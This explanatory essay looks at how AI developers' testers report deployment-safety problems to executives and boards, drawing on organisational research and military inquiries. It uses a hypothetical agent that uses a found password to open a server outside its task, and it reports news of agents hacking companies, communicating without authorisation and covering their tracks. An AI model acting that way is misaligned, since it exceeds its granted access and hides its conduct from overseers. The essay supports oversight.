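# Reporting deployment-safety problems directly to senior leadership at AI developers

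## What counts as reporting a safety problem to senior leadership?

Reporting a safety problem to senior leadership means telling senior leaders that a system may not be safe to use. Senior leaders are the people who can stop the system, delay it or pay for a remedy, which at an AI developer means the chief executive, a few other executives and the board of directors. They seldom see the problem themselves, unlike the frontline team that tests, operates, monitors or maintains the system. That team usually works several levels below them, under managers with a launch date to meet. Armed forces and aerospace agencies dealt with this distance between leaders and frontline teams long before AI developers did, and much of what is known about it comes from inquiries into their failures.

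Suppose that a week before launch, a tester asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) to tidy a folder of files. In two of forty runs, the agent finds a password in one of the files and uses it to access a server outside the task. The tester writes this up for the team lead.

The tester can repeat the runs, keep the logs and refuse to mark the test as passed, but cannot delay the launch. The team lead can assign more people to the problem or patch it, and also decides whether to tell anyone more senior this week. The head of safety can compare the finding with other tests and give advice. At OpenAI, an internal committee gives this advice, and OpenAI says the committee can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections.

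The chief executive decides whether to launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, leadership may approve or reject the advice it gets, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise gives the final decision on a risk assessment to the chief executive and one designated officer, who inform the board afterwards. The board must approve, however, if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' systems already pose. A board committee can ask for the evidence and question the executives, and the full board can replace them. But the person who can stop the launch on the day is three steps removed from the test and knows the agent only through what others have written about it.

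Developers use their newest models in-house before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period lasts weeks or months. They give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If the company's engineers already use the agent in the invented case, executives have to consider withdrawing it from internal use as well as delaying its launch.

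### Faults, safeguards and readiness

A deployment-safety problem is a fault, missing safeguard, unexpected behaviour or lack of readiness that bears on whether people should use an AI system, inside or outside the company. It is something specific that a person has noticed and could report. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses a similar phrase more broadly, to mean the general difficulty of keeping a released model from causing harm.

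A fault is a problem in the system itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story. A comparable military fault is an armoured vehicle shaking hard enough to injure its crew.

A system with a missing or weak safeguard may behave well for months, but nothing would catch it if it misbehaved. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees wrote to executives about such a gap, saying the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. A missile range has a similar gap if its safety officer has no working way to destroy a missile that goes off course.

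A lack of readiness is a problem with staff, monitoring rotas or response plans. For example, a developer might release the agent on a Friday when nobody on the weekend shift knows how to revoke its passwords, and before anyone has agreed who will phone a company if the agent gets into its server.

The distinction matters because different people have the authority to fix each kind of problem. Engineers can often repair a fault without asking for approval. A safeguard may need money, computing power or a slower schedule, and a gap in readiness may need new staff or a later date. Only an executive can grant these. A tester who files a readiness gap as a software bug is likely to get a software fix instead of the staff or time needed. One event can also expose all three problems, as when the agent uses the password, no alarm sounds when it opens the server, and no one who could shut it out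 is on duty.

### What the report asks for, and which way it goes

The tester can report a problem to get a decision or only to make senior leaders aware of it. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority. When the tester escalates to get a decision, they set out a choice between delaying the launch, launching with fewer permissions, and accepting the risk, with enough evidence for the leader to choose. Reporting for awareness happens earlier, when the tester tells a senior person that the agent has twice left its task, that nobody yet knows why, and that the tester expects an answer by Thursday. Staff will wait for proof while the launch date approaches if the company welcomes only finished cases, but executives will stop reading if staff send them every doubt.

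Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on reports that someone may have breached the company's policy, whether or not they are substantiated. The company also promptly notifies the board of any report that it substantiates and that involves a material safety risk. A quarterly update can reveal a pattern but is too infrequent to help with a launch seven days away. The tester's finding might not qualify for either kind of notice, because an agent can leave its task without any employee having broken a rule. For other concerns, Anthropic lists a general forum, as well as an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services.

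The route matters as much as the request. The management line is the chain of managers from a frontline worker to the chief executive. A direct line is a route to senior leadership that does not pass through the managers responsible for delivering the system. If the tester skips their own manager and writes to the head of product, who owns the launch date, the report goes up two levels, but the line is not direct because the head of product is also responsible for delivery. A direct line can also start with a senior employee. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, accepts that a chief risk officer may report straight to the board and notes that some regulators require it.

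All of these are internal reporting, because the information stays inside the company. Whistleblowing usually means that an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing to someone outside the management line, most often someone outside the company, such as a regulator, legislator or journalist. The boundary is loose, and Schuett also counts employees who report misconduct to the company's own auditors as whistleblowers. But whistleblowing implies an accusation, and the tester's note doesn't contain one.

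Notifying a regulator is something the company does, not the employee, usually to comply with a law or code. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for developers to report on the risks of internal use. A company could file such a report without its chief executive ever hearing of the tester's two runs, and the chief executive could know every detail of a problem that no rule requires the company to disclose.

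### Who owns the system, and who checks it

The system owner is the person or organisation that builds or runs a system and is responsible for delivering it. OpenAI owned the agents that hacked the software company Hugging Face in 2026. Owners generally know more about their systems than anyone else but also stand to lose the most from a bad finding.

Self-reporting is an owner's account of the safety of its own system. For example, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which its experts draft and its chief executive and designated officer approve. Calling an account self-reporting does not imply that it is false, and Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

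Assurance means that people outside the delivery team check whether a safety claim is true and whether the controls work. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't assess substantive outcomes, so from a clean result the board would learn that the right people had approved a Risk Report, but very little about whether they should have approved it.

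A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a set of test results, it must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. In a 2024 policy revision that drew on safety-case methods, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from dangerous levels of capability. For the invented agent, one step of the argument might be that it cannot reach any server outside its task. The tester's two runs disprove that claim. Unless someone reports the finding to whoever maintains the safety case, the executives will keep relying on an argument that no longer holds.

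The three lines model divides these duties within an organisation. People in first-line roles deliver the product and manage its risks. Those in second-line roles supply expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports to the board. The IIA describes the lines as roles that operate at the same time, and one team may hold both first- and second-line duties. The second line is never fully independent, because it remains part of management. Internal audit is meant to be independent, so the board hires and dismisses its head and can meet that person without executives present, and auditors decline to give assurance on work they were recently responsible for.

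The IIA replaced its older paper on the Three Lines Model with a new text on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The new text keeps the core structure and expands the guidance on accountability, independence and coordination (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

At an AI developer, the researchers who build and test an agent would hold first-line roles. OpenAI's internal advisory committee does a kind of second-line work, since it reviews safeguards and makes recommendations while others decide. An internal auditor would check whether forty runs were enough to find the behaviour and whether the write-up reached the person who needed it, but would not rule on whether the agent was safe. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust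 that report. Without the audit function, the board hears about risk mainly from the managers it is supposed to oversee.

### Four ways a report can fail

Reporting can fail because nobody reports the problem, someone softens or stops the report, or the report reaches senior leadership and nobody acts on it.

Concerns that nobody reports are the hardest to study because they leave no record. Insiders may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of retaliation. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed addressed an open letter to the company's board committee and advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns (Financial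 Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its signatories no longer work with the people whose fear they describe. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, though, staff who believe the signatories may stay silent.

A softened report still moves up the organisation, but it makes the problem sound less serious. For example, "The agent used a password it found to open a server" becomes "occasional departures from scope", and then "minor behavioural issues, fix in progress". Each version may be defensible, but the last one will not delay a launch. Schuett points out that developers often evaluate their own models during training, and that people with strong incentives to deploy quickly may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. He also warns that executives may tell part-time directors what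 they think the directors want to hear.

A report stops when someone who has received it does not pass it on. This can happen in good faith, as when a team lead believes that a patch has settled the matter. It can also happen at the last step, between the chief executive and the board. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them, though Schuett advises caution because many details never became public.

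Sometimes senior leaders receive a report and do nothing about it. But an executive who weighs the tester's finding and accepts the risk has acted on it, perhaps wrongly. The two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring did reach top executives, months before the company's agents attacked other organisations. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprinted the same New York Times report as Business Standard. If that account is accurate, the executives addressed the schedule but not the question about monitoring.

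Delay makes this failure harder to judge. In November 2026 five people told Reuters that staff worries about OpenAI's internal security, including overly broad access to documents, had reached its executives and board, according to Mediafax's Romanian-language article *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The worries were more about protecting the company's secrets than about deploying its models. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access, and one source said that in August the company had moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

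## Why does bad news weaken or stop on its way up?

Suppose the tester writes a full page about the agent that found a password and used it to open a server. The team lead cuts the page to a paragraph, the head of product cuts the paragraph to a line in a weekly update, and the chief executive sees a chart with one coloured dot for each product. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have proposed several reasons why reports shrink or vanish, and the remedy depends on the reason. Removing layers of management would preserve detail that busy people would otherwise cut, but it would do little for a tester who is afraid of the chief executive.

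### Loss through layers

Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied government offices, compared the problem in 1965 to the children's game of whispering a message down a line. According to Haeffele and Hobson in *Inside Leviathan*, he argued that the error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) reached a similar view of large organisations whose output has no market price, such as ministries and armies. He thought officials inevitably distort what they pass upwards, and that under many common conditions the distortions add up from level to level instead of cancelling out. The people at the top may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed and wanted.

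Downs expanded the theory into a 1967 book. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites the book for the simpler claim that a message changes a great deal if many officials each condense it a little before passing it on. Downs offered these claims as hypotheses, without measurements.

Such losses could add up quickly. If each layer passes on 80% of what it receives, 64% of the content survives two layers (0.8 × 0.8) and 33% survives five (0.8⁵). Cutting the five layers to two would therefore raise the share that survives from 33% to 64%, but better summaries could achieve nearly as much. If all five layers passed on 90%, 59% would survive.

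Alternatively, p can be the chance that each layer passes on the sentence that matters. The chief executive then has a 33% chance of hearing about the password. This interpretation fits safety problems better, because a summary can keep 90% of a test report and still omit the only finding that should delay a launch.

The 80% figure is invented, and real losses can't be so uniform. The Volcker Alliance's *People on People on People* counts 17 layers of appointees in the US cabinet departments when John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, and 71 when Donald Trump took office in 2017. No message passes through all 71 layers, but if one did, less than a millionth of it would remain under the formula.

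Some kinds of information probably pass through a hierarchy more easily than others. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* uses 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of controlling staff. Control over output (what people produce) passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while control over behaviour (how people work) showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Upward reports differ from control, but if they follow the same pattern, a count such as "two runs in forty" should reach senior leadership more easily than an explanation of what the agent did in those runs.

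The formula also leaves out checking one source against another. Downs wrote that duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle levels look inefficient, but leaders need them to find out how much the official channel distorts information. If a warning has a 33% chance of getting through one chain of five layers, also sending it through a second, independent chain of the same length gives it about a 55% chance of arriving at least once. Two chains inside one company are rarely independent, though, since both may run through the same head of safety.

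News can also become more alarming as it travels. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass messages about a risk through chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the way, as PsyPost's *Risk perception* describes, but the participants' sense of danger grew. These were laypeople in a laboratory, with no launch date at stake. Managers passing a report upward also tend to lose detail, but they may want the risk to sound smaller, so the number of layers alone cannot predict whether the report will become more or less alarming.

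### Reluctance to carry bad news

In a 1970 experiment, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back bad news simply because it is bad. They designed the experiment to exclude other explanations, such as the recipient's past behaviour towards the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message (The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* lists them all). Each participant learned that a stranger called Glen should phone home for some news, which was either good or bad. According to Vaswani (2014), a student's summary of the experiment, all but one participant gave him the message after he prompted them. But participants were more willing to tell him that the news was good than that it was bad. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

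The result resembles a softened report more than a suppressed one. A manager who tells the chief executive that "testing turned something up" has passed on a message, as the participants did, but has left the chief executive to find out how bad the problem is.

Later experiments reproduced the effect but supported different explanations for it. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), one woman in each of 165 pairs gave the other good or bad news while researchers timed her response. The effect appeared among both friends and strangers, and the data best fitted the explanation that people worry about how they look to others. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, 309 people communicated face to face, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news whichever channel the recipient had used to contact them, and the pattern better fitted a private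 fear of upsetting the recipient.

An anonymous form should help staff report bad news if they mainly worry about how they look, but it may help less if they dislike causing distress. A 1979 field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, gives some support to the distress explanation. Researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them, and counted how many the finders returned. The finders did not know the recipient and could stay anonymous, yet they returned more cards with good news than with bad. The gap appeared only when the message was important, and not at all in Madrid.

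These experiments involved personal news and brief encounters. No one had a boss to report to, and no one could lose a job or delay a product. People showed some reluctance to share bad news even without those pressures, but the experiments don't measure how much of the silence at a company that reluctance explains.

### Ambition, distrust and unspoken rules

In 1962, William Read studied the question in companies by asking managers and their superiors separately about the problems the manager faced. He treated close agreement as a sign that the manager had kept the superior well informed. Managers who most wanted promotion tended to keep their superiors less well informed, and the link was stronger among those who distrusted their superior. This correlation doesn't prove that ambition caused the poor reporting, since ambitious people may, for instance, take on harder jobs whose problems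 are more difficult to explain.

But later surveys of technical projects support the same conclusion. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article in which researchers summarise 14 of their own studies, describes a survey of about 250 team members on US state government projects. People with higher career aspirations or a greater appetite for risk were more likely to misreport. Misreporting was also more common in workplaces that supported self-interested behaviour than in those where staff kept strictly to rules or professional codes.

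When the researchers asked members of the Project Management Institute whether they would expose a hypothetical failing project, trust in their supervisor influenced their answers more than any other factor in the study. Project managers also said they would be less candid about a project that someone in senior management had repeatedly championed. One interviewee called it "career suicide" to tell an executive vice president to end a favourite project. At an AI developer, a new model that a tester has doubts about is likely to have this kind of support from senior management.

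People can also keep quiet without weighing the danger each time. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied firmly held, rarely examined beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In the first of four studies, they interviewed people at a large corporation and found that such beliefs contributed to a reluctance to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. A later study surveyed how widely people held these beliefs. Sometimes people stayed silent because speaking up "seems wrong or out of place" (quoted from the paper in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*), rather than because they felt afraid.

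Detert and Edmondson identified five beliefs, which a reader's notes, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), list briefly. Each could stop the tester:

- The boss will take criticism of a piece of work personally, so criticism of the agent will sound like criticism of the person who approved it.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking, so the tester should wait until someone knows why the agent used the password.
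- One should not bypass the boss, so the tester should not write to a board member.
- One should not embarrass the boss, so the tester should not raise the matter in the launch meeting.
- Speaking up harms careers.

The belief about solid data discourages reporting for awareness, which is useful only because it comes before proof. These beliefs may not come from anything a manager did, since people may bring them from earlier jobs or from childhood. More recently, *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* proposed a model of how colleagues come to share such beliefs in teams and whole organisations. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009) links a general climate of silence to people's willingness to report problems on information technology (IT) projects.

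Nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires. It is good evidence of what people believe but weaker evidence of what they do, particularly when they are asked about a hypothetical project. People also find it hard to report beliefs they have never noticed they hold.

### How often do status reports mislead?

Software projects offer more direct evidence, because project managers regularly tell executives how the work is going. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace examined the records of 56 experienced software project managers in 2007. The managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and their bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which implies that at least 40% of their reports made a project look better than the manager thought it was.

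Managers can also misjudge a project and report that judgement honestly, so bias is not the only source of error. Snow and colleagues concluded that pessimists gave the most accurate reports, because their negative bias tended to offset their mistakes. An executive who assumes every project is worse than reported would therefore judge the pessimists' projects too harshly and still trust the optimists' reports too much.

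In 2009, Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith asked 561 project managers how they had reported to the executive in charge of a recent project. Managers were more likely to slant their reports if the executive had a lot of power over them, if they distrusted the executive, or if the executive communicated poorly. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that the executive's power over the manager's future career was a strong predictor of optimistic reports. Optimistic slanting lowered the quality of reporting, and better reporting went along with better project performance. The direction of cause is harder to establish, because a project that is going well is easier to report on honestly, and a manager whose project failed may look back on the executive with less trust.

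*Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who worked on government computer systems, found more bias in reports on projects that were large, important or short of controls. The launch of a new AI model is large and important to its developer, but whether it also lacks controls would vary by company.

People may also delay a report while they try to fix the problem. In a study described in MIT Sloan Management Review, employees were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought it was their own responsibility or if they thought they had enough time to correct it. The "leave it with me" attitude in Britain's Ajax armoured-vehicle programme is a military example. The delay can look like diligence, but it uses up time in which the chief executive could have arranged a second test.

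Blame has a similar effect, but it varies between countries. When people could shift the blame to an outside supplier, American participants became more willing to report bad news, but South Korean participants did not. The Korean participants were more likely to hide bad news for a long time if they thought this would give their team longer to solve the problem. AI developers have staff in many countries, so the same reporting rule may produce different behaviour in different teams.

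More scrutiny can make reporting worse. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, found that in some projects, teams that thought their auditors were unfair and added no value became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive. A chief executive who responds to a misleading report by demanding more reports may therefore get more misleading ones, though the study does not suggest that companies should stop checking.

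People may be more open about dangerous products than about late ones, so an engineer who would keep quiet about a budget problem might well speak up about an AI agent that breaks into servers. In another of the studies, people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news when a defective product could harm others. However, most of this research concerns projects that threatened to waste money, and none of it took place at an AI developer.

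### What happens when managers combine coloured ratings?

People sometimes lie in status reports, as with false readiness reports in the US Army, but a report can also mislead when every rating in it is honest. Many organisations rate progress as red, amber or green. Suppose a test is rated green if at least 90% of runs are clean. The agent stayed within its task in 38 of 40 runs, or 95%, so its test is green. The chart therefore doesn't show the password, even though nobody has tried to hide it.

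Suppose the launch review gives one of three colours to each of six items: the agent's behaviour, its permissions, the alarms, the weekend rota, the response plan and the customer documents. There are 729 possible combinations, but the chief executive sees a single dot in one of three colours, so someone has to choose how to combine the six ratings.

If the review averages the ratings, with green worth one point, amber two and red three, then five greens and one red average 1.3 and come out green. A launch with good documents can therefore be rated green even though an alarm is missing. If the review takes the worst rating instead, the missing alarm makes the whole launch red, but executives can't tell from that rating whether one item is in trouble or all six are. On a large project something is usually red, so executives may get used to seeing red and stop asking about it, and managers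 may start to rate doubtful items as amber to avoid a red result.

Combined ratings also hide how risks add up. Suppose an amber rating means a safeguard has a 90% chance of working, and the launch is safe only if every safeguard works. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of a safe launch is 90% with one amber safeguard, 73% with three and 53% with six. Under the worst-rating rule, the dot is amber in all three cases. The colours also don't show whether safeguards depend on the same understaffed team, which would make them likely to fail together.

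A company can avoid much of this with little effort by sending the worst finding up in its own sentence, next to the combined colour. The chief executive would then read that the agent opened a server outside its task in two of forty runs, and could ask why the dot beside it is green.

### Why a sensible manager may stay vague

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave a different explanation for vague reports. In their model, a sender who knows something reports to a receiver, who decides what to do. The sender gives up nothing by sending the report, and the receiver can't check it. Both know how far apart their interests are. Crawford and Sobel showed that the further apart those interests are, the less precise a report must be for the receiver to believe it.

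Suppose the agent needs a delay of between 0 and 12 weeks before it is safe to launch. The team lead knows the right length, while the chief executive considers every length equally likely. The chief executive wants exactly the delay the agent needs. The lead, who has promised customers a date, always wants one week less. Both would rather miss their preferred delay by a little than by a lot, in either direction.

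If the chief executive believed exact figures, a lead who knew the agent needed seven weeks would report six. The chief executive would learn to add a week, so the lead would report five to keep the chief executive expecting six. This would continue until the chief executive could learn nothing from the figures.

Two broad reports can still work. The lead reports a "short delay" if the agent needs less than eight weeks and a "long delay" if it needs more. The chief executive responds with the middle of the range, which is four weeks for a short delay and ten for a long one. The lead then has no reason to mislead. If the agent needs nine weeks, the lead would like eight, which is closer to ten than to four, so the lead reports a long delay. The boundary falls at eight because a lead whose agent needs exactly eight weeks would like seven, which is halfway between four and ten.

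The detail that can survive depends on how far apart the two people are:

| How much less delay the lead wants | Most detailed set of reports that the chief executive can believe |
|---|---|
| Half a week | 0 to 6 weeks, 6 to 10 weeks, 10 to 12 weeks |
| One week | 0 to 8 weeks, 8 to 12 weeks |
| Two weeks | 0 to 10 weeks, 10 to 12 weeks |
| Three weeks or more | None, so the chief executive settles on 6 weeks whatever the lead reports |

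A lead who wants to launch early has an incentive to report a short delay, so the chief executive can trust that report only if it is vague enough to cover a wide range of cases. A report of a long delay goes against the lead's wishes and can therefore be more exact. By this reasoning, executives should ask more questions about good news from a delivery manager than about bad news.

The chief executive in this example loses information but is not misled on average. Over many launches with a one-week gap, the delays would still average six weeks, which is correct. *Accept or Reject* points out that this changes when the receiver has only two options, because a biased sender can then persuade the receiver to act differently. Suppose risk is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the chief executive would launch below 50 while the lead would launch below 60. The lead reports "ready" for everything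 below 60. The average risk among those cases is 30, so a chief executive who judges by the average will launch every time the lead reports "ready", even knowing that the lead does this. In one case out of ten, the launch goes ahead with a risk between 50 and 60, which the chief executive would have refused with full information. Deciding whether to launch on Friday is closer to this case than choosing a delay of up to 12 weeks is.

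Crawford and Sobel's account is a mathematical model and includes no data on managers. It fits best when the executive cannot check a report. It fits the tester's case less well, because the chief executive can use the logs to have another team repeat the forty runs. The basic model also leaves out reputation, which matters to a lead who expects to report to the same executive for years.

### What could a direct line remove?

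A direct line would help most with lost detail. If the tester's page goes straight to a board member, nobody has reduced it to a coloured dot on the way. With only one person in between, and the invented 80% chance from earlier that each person passes a finding on, the finding's chance of arriving rises from 33% to 80%. This gain depends on few people using the line. A director who receives 300 such pages a month will need an assistant to summarise them, which adds a new layer.

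A direct reporting line would also bypass managers who have a reason to be vague. The tester hasn't promised anyone a launch date, so their interests may be closer to the chief executive's than the team lead's are. If so, the chief executive could believe a more exact report from the tester. But testers can be biased too. Some safety staff would accept a much longer delay than their chief executive would, and a chief executive who knows this will discount their warnings just as they would a delivery manager's reassurances.

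Middle managers can also help. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extended the strategic account to chains of people who each have their own interests. In its model, intermediaries can improve the information that arrives, but only if some people in the chain choose their reports partly at random. Managers can help in more ordinary ways too. For example, the team lead may know that the server was a dummy that another team had set up for practice, and so spare the chief executive an unnecessary alarm.

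A direct line to senior leadership would not remove the reluctance to report bad news, and could increase it. A chief executive has more power over a tester's career than a team lead has, and surveys of project managers associate greater power with less honest reports. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that project managers also report to a separate office, led by someone who acts as a mentor and has less power over them. At an AI developer, perhaps someone other than the chief executive should be the first to receive reports sent through the direct line. The belief that one should not bypass the boss is also a reason not to use the line. Leaders might weaken that belief by inviting reports often and thanking people for minor ones, but publishing an email address is unlikely to be enough.

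A direct line also cannot make a leader act. Researchers call it the "deaf effect" when a decision-maker treats bad news as irrelevant, or overrules it, and carries on. According to *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), this happens more often when decision-makers have an illusion of control or see their surroundings as highly political. In an experiment with 60 students, the messenger's credibility affected whether the students considered the bad news relevant. A follow-up found that people were more likely to ignore a messenger without an official role in reporting such news. A direct line could help if it came with a recognised role. But auditors, who have one, told the same group of researchers that executives often played down or ignored their findings.

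The launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, had both kinds of failure. Some lawmakers said Congress had heard as late as September 2013 that the project was on track. But an outside consulting firm had warned clearly of trouble in late March, and some high-ranking White House officials were reportedly briefed on the warning in April. The $630 million site opened on 1 October anyway, and for the first couple of weeks it worked so badly that it seemed to endanger the health reform it was meant to deliver.

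## What did inquiries find about military equipment and readiness reports?

Military inquiries have investigated problems such as soldiers patrolling in the wrong vehicle or a ship sailing with an untrained crew. In some cases, people lower down had hidden the problem from commanders. In others, officers had reported it in writing and discussed it with the heads of the armed forces long before anyone fixed it. Sometimes senior leaders asked for more than their units could do, so no truthful report could have satisfied them.

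### A vehicle that nobody had to request

Britain joined the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 and kept troops there until 2009. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official investigation led by Sir John Chilcot, found that these troops did not have enough protected vehicles, helicopters and surveillance aircraft. It concluded that the delays in supplying them "should not have been tolerated".

Roadside bombs became a threat about a month after the invasion of Iraq. On 1 September 2003, a review by the British headquarters in southern Iraq described how troops were coping by using stripped-down Land Rovers, with sentries keeping watch from the top. It recommended armoured four-wheel-drive vehicles. Four days later, a Ministry of Defence working group discussed how to provide them.

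The ministry had few options. It had plenty of Snatch Land Rovers, lightly armoured vehicles that the army used in Northern Ireland, and sent 180 of them. The Inquiry considered this fully justifiable as a stopgap. But the Snatch had reached the end of its planned life in 2002, and its chassis could not carry much more armour. The ministry needed a better vehicle for the longer term, and spent almost three years trying to define the requirements for one.

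| Date | Progress towards a better patrol vehicle |
|---|---|
| January 2002 | The ministry has a draft of an urgent request to replace the Snatch |
| July to September 2003 | The ministry holds two workshops and decides that the requirement needs more work |
| June 2004 | The army's top committee hears that Iraq and Afghanistan need a coherent plan for protected vehicles |
| October 2004 | A strategy exists, but nobody clearly speaks for the people who will use the vehicles |
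| July 2005 | The ministry's investment board approves upgrades to the Snatch and warns that it has still seen no analysis to support a way forward |
| January 2006 | The army's top committee decides to take its concerns to a minister, Lord Drayson |
| 26 June 2006 | The Defence Secretary, Des Browne, announces a review of armoured vehicles |
| 19 July 2006 | Lieutenant General Nicholas Houghton, the Chief of Joint Operations, formally requests a medium-weight vehicle |
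| 30 December 2006 | The first four of the new vehicles, called Mastiffs, have reached Iraq |

Houghton's request came almost three years after the headquarters in Iraq had asked for better protection, but only 23 days after Browne announced his review. The Mastiff was a modified version of an existing vehicle, the Cougar, which the US Army had used since 2004. The British Army had sent another version of the Cougar to Bosnia in 2003–04.

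The Inquiry traced much of the delay to a gap in the rules. Once someone had submitted an urgent request for equipment, everyone knew which headquarters was responsible for it. But any user could submit one, so no single person or team was accountable if nobody submitted an essential request. The ministry told the Inquiry that there was "no simple answer" to the question of who was mainly responsible for spotting equipment gaps, which the Inquiry called unacceptable.

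This failure can happen without fear, ambition or dishonesty, because each officer can see that the vehicle is inadequate and reasonably assume that someone else has asked for another. A tester at an AI developer could make the same assumption about a missing alarm if anyone may ask for it but nobody is required to.

Requests did succeed when they had senior support. The ministry supplied electronic equipment to counter the bombs and better protection for two other types of armoured vehicle. A 2010 army analysis cited by the Inquiry found that urgent requests were more likely to succeed if they had a strong sponsor in the army or the ministry. Staff in London, not troops in Iraq, drew up the request for the Mastiff.

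The Inquiry found no evidence that a shortage of money directly prevented the purchase. But the army's leaders were trying to protect a much larger programme of future armoured vehicles, the Future Rapid Effect System, and Drayson believed they feared losing part of its budget to a replacement for the Snatch. The Inquiry accepted that this might be part of the explanation. It also pointed to over-optimism about how soon British troops would leave, since an expensive vehicle looks like a poor purchase if the troops may be home before it arrives.

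### Bad news that reached the Chiefs of Staff

The Iraq Inquiry's main lesson on reporting concerns "ground truth", meaning actual conditions. The Inquiry praised the armed forces' "can do" attitude, their determination to get on with the job however hard it is, but warned that this attitude "can prevent ground truth from reaching senior ears". On several occasions the Prime Minister, the Foreign Secretary or the head of the army visited Iraq and found the situation much worse than they had expected from the reports.

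The Inquiry recommended countering optimism bias with effective audit, through a change in the culture of reporting, several channels of information from inside and outside the organisation, and visits. These would catch different errors. A second channel lets leaders cross-check reports, which Downs thought they needed to do. A visitor can hear directly from people whose views would normally be summarised several times, though a minister may see only one base on one day. Changing the culture would uncover problems that the other two methods miss, but it is the hardest to arrange or check.

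Leaders did lack information at times. Before the invasion, ministers were not fully aware of the risks when they agreed to send more forces sooner than planned. During the fighting, the ministry and its operational headquarters did not fully know what was happening on the ground, partly because the ministry had no effective system for tracking its equipment. It had identified this weakness in earlier operations and exercises. Without such a system, even a well-intentioned officer could not have reported where all the equipment was.

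After the invasion, however, senior leaders did hear a good deal of bad news. Commanders had too few ways to watch the area they controlled. Their main drone, the Phoenix, could fly only from November to April because it was not designed for high temperatures. In February 2005 the Directorate of Operational Capability, a ministry body that studied lessons from operations, described surveillance as the most significant shortfall since the invasion. In April 2006 it reported that the same gap had appeared in all recent operations. The Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, discussed both reports. A leased drone improved surveillance in April 2007, 26 months after the first report.

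Something similar happened with helicopters. In October 2005 General Sir Mike Jackson, the head of the army, wrote that the helicopter fleet was "creaking badly". Two months later the British commander in southern Iraq wrote that he urgently needed more aircraft and crews. Browne and Drayson intervened in August 2006. When a senior officer then proposed waiting until October to consider options, Browne replied, "No: it should happen tomorrow!" By December 2007 he was describing helicopter support in Iraq as generally satisfactory.

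The Iraq Inquiry's account of optimism bias fits these cases better than the idea that subordinates stayed silent. The Inquiry found that decision-makers regularly received candid warnings from intelligence assessments and some commanders but gave them too little weight. By default they treated bad events as isolated incidents, so they didn't always look for underlying causes. An executive who reads that an agent left its task in two of forty runs could make the same mistake, particularly if another team reported something similar the month before.

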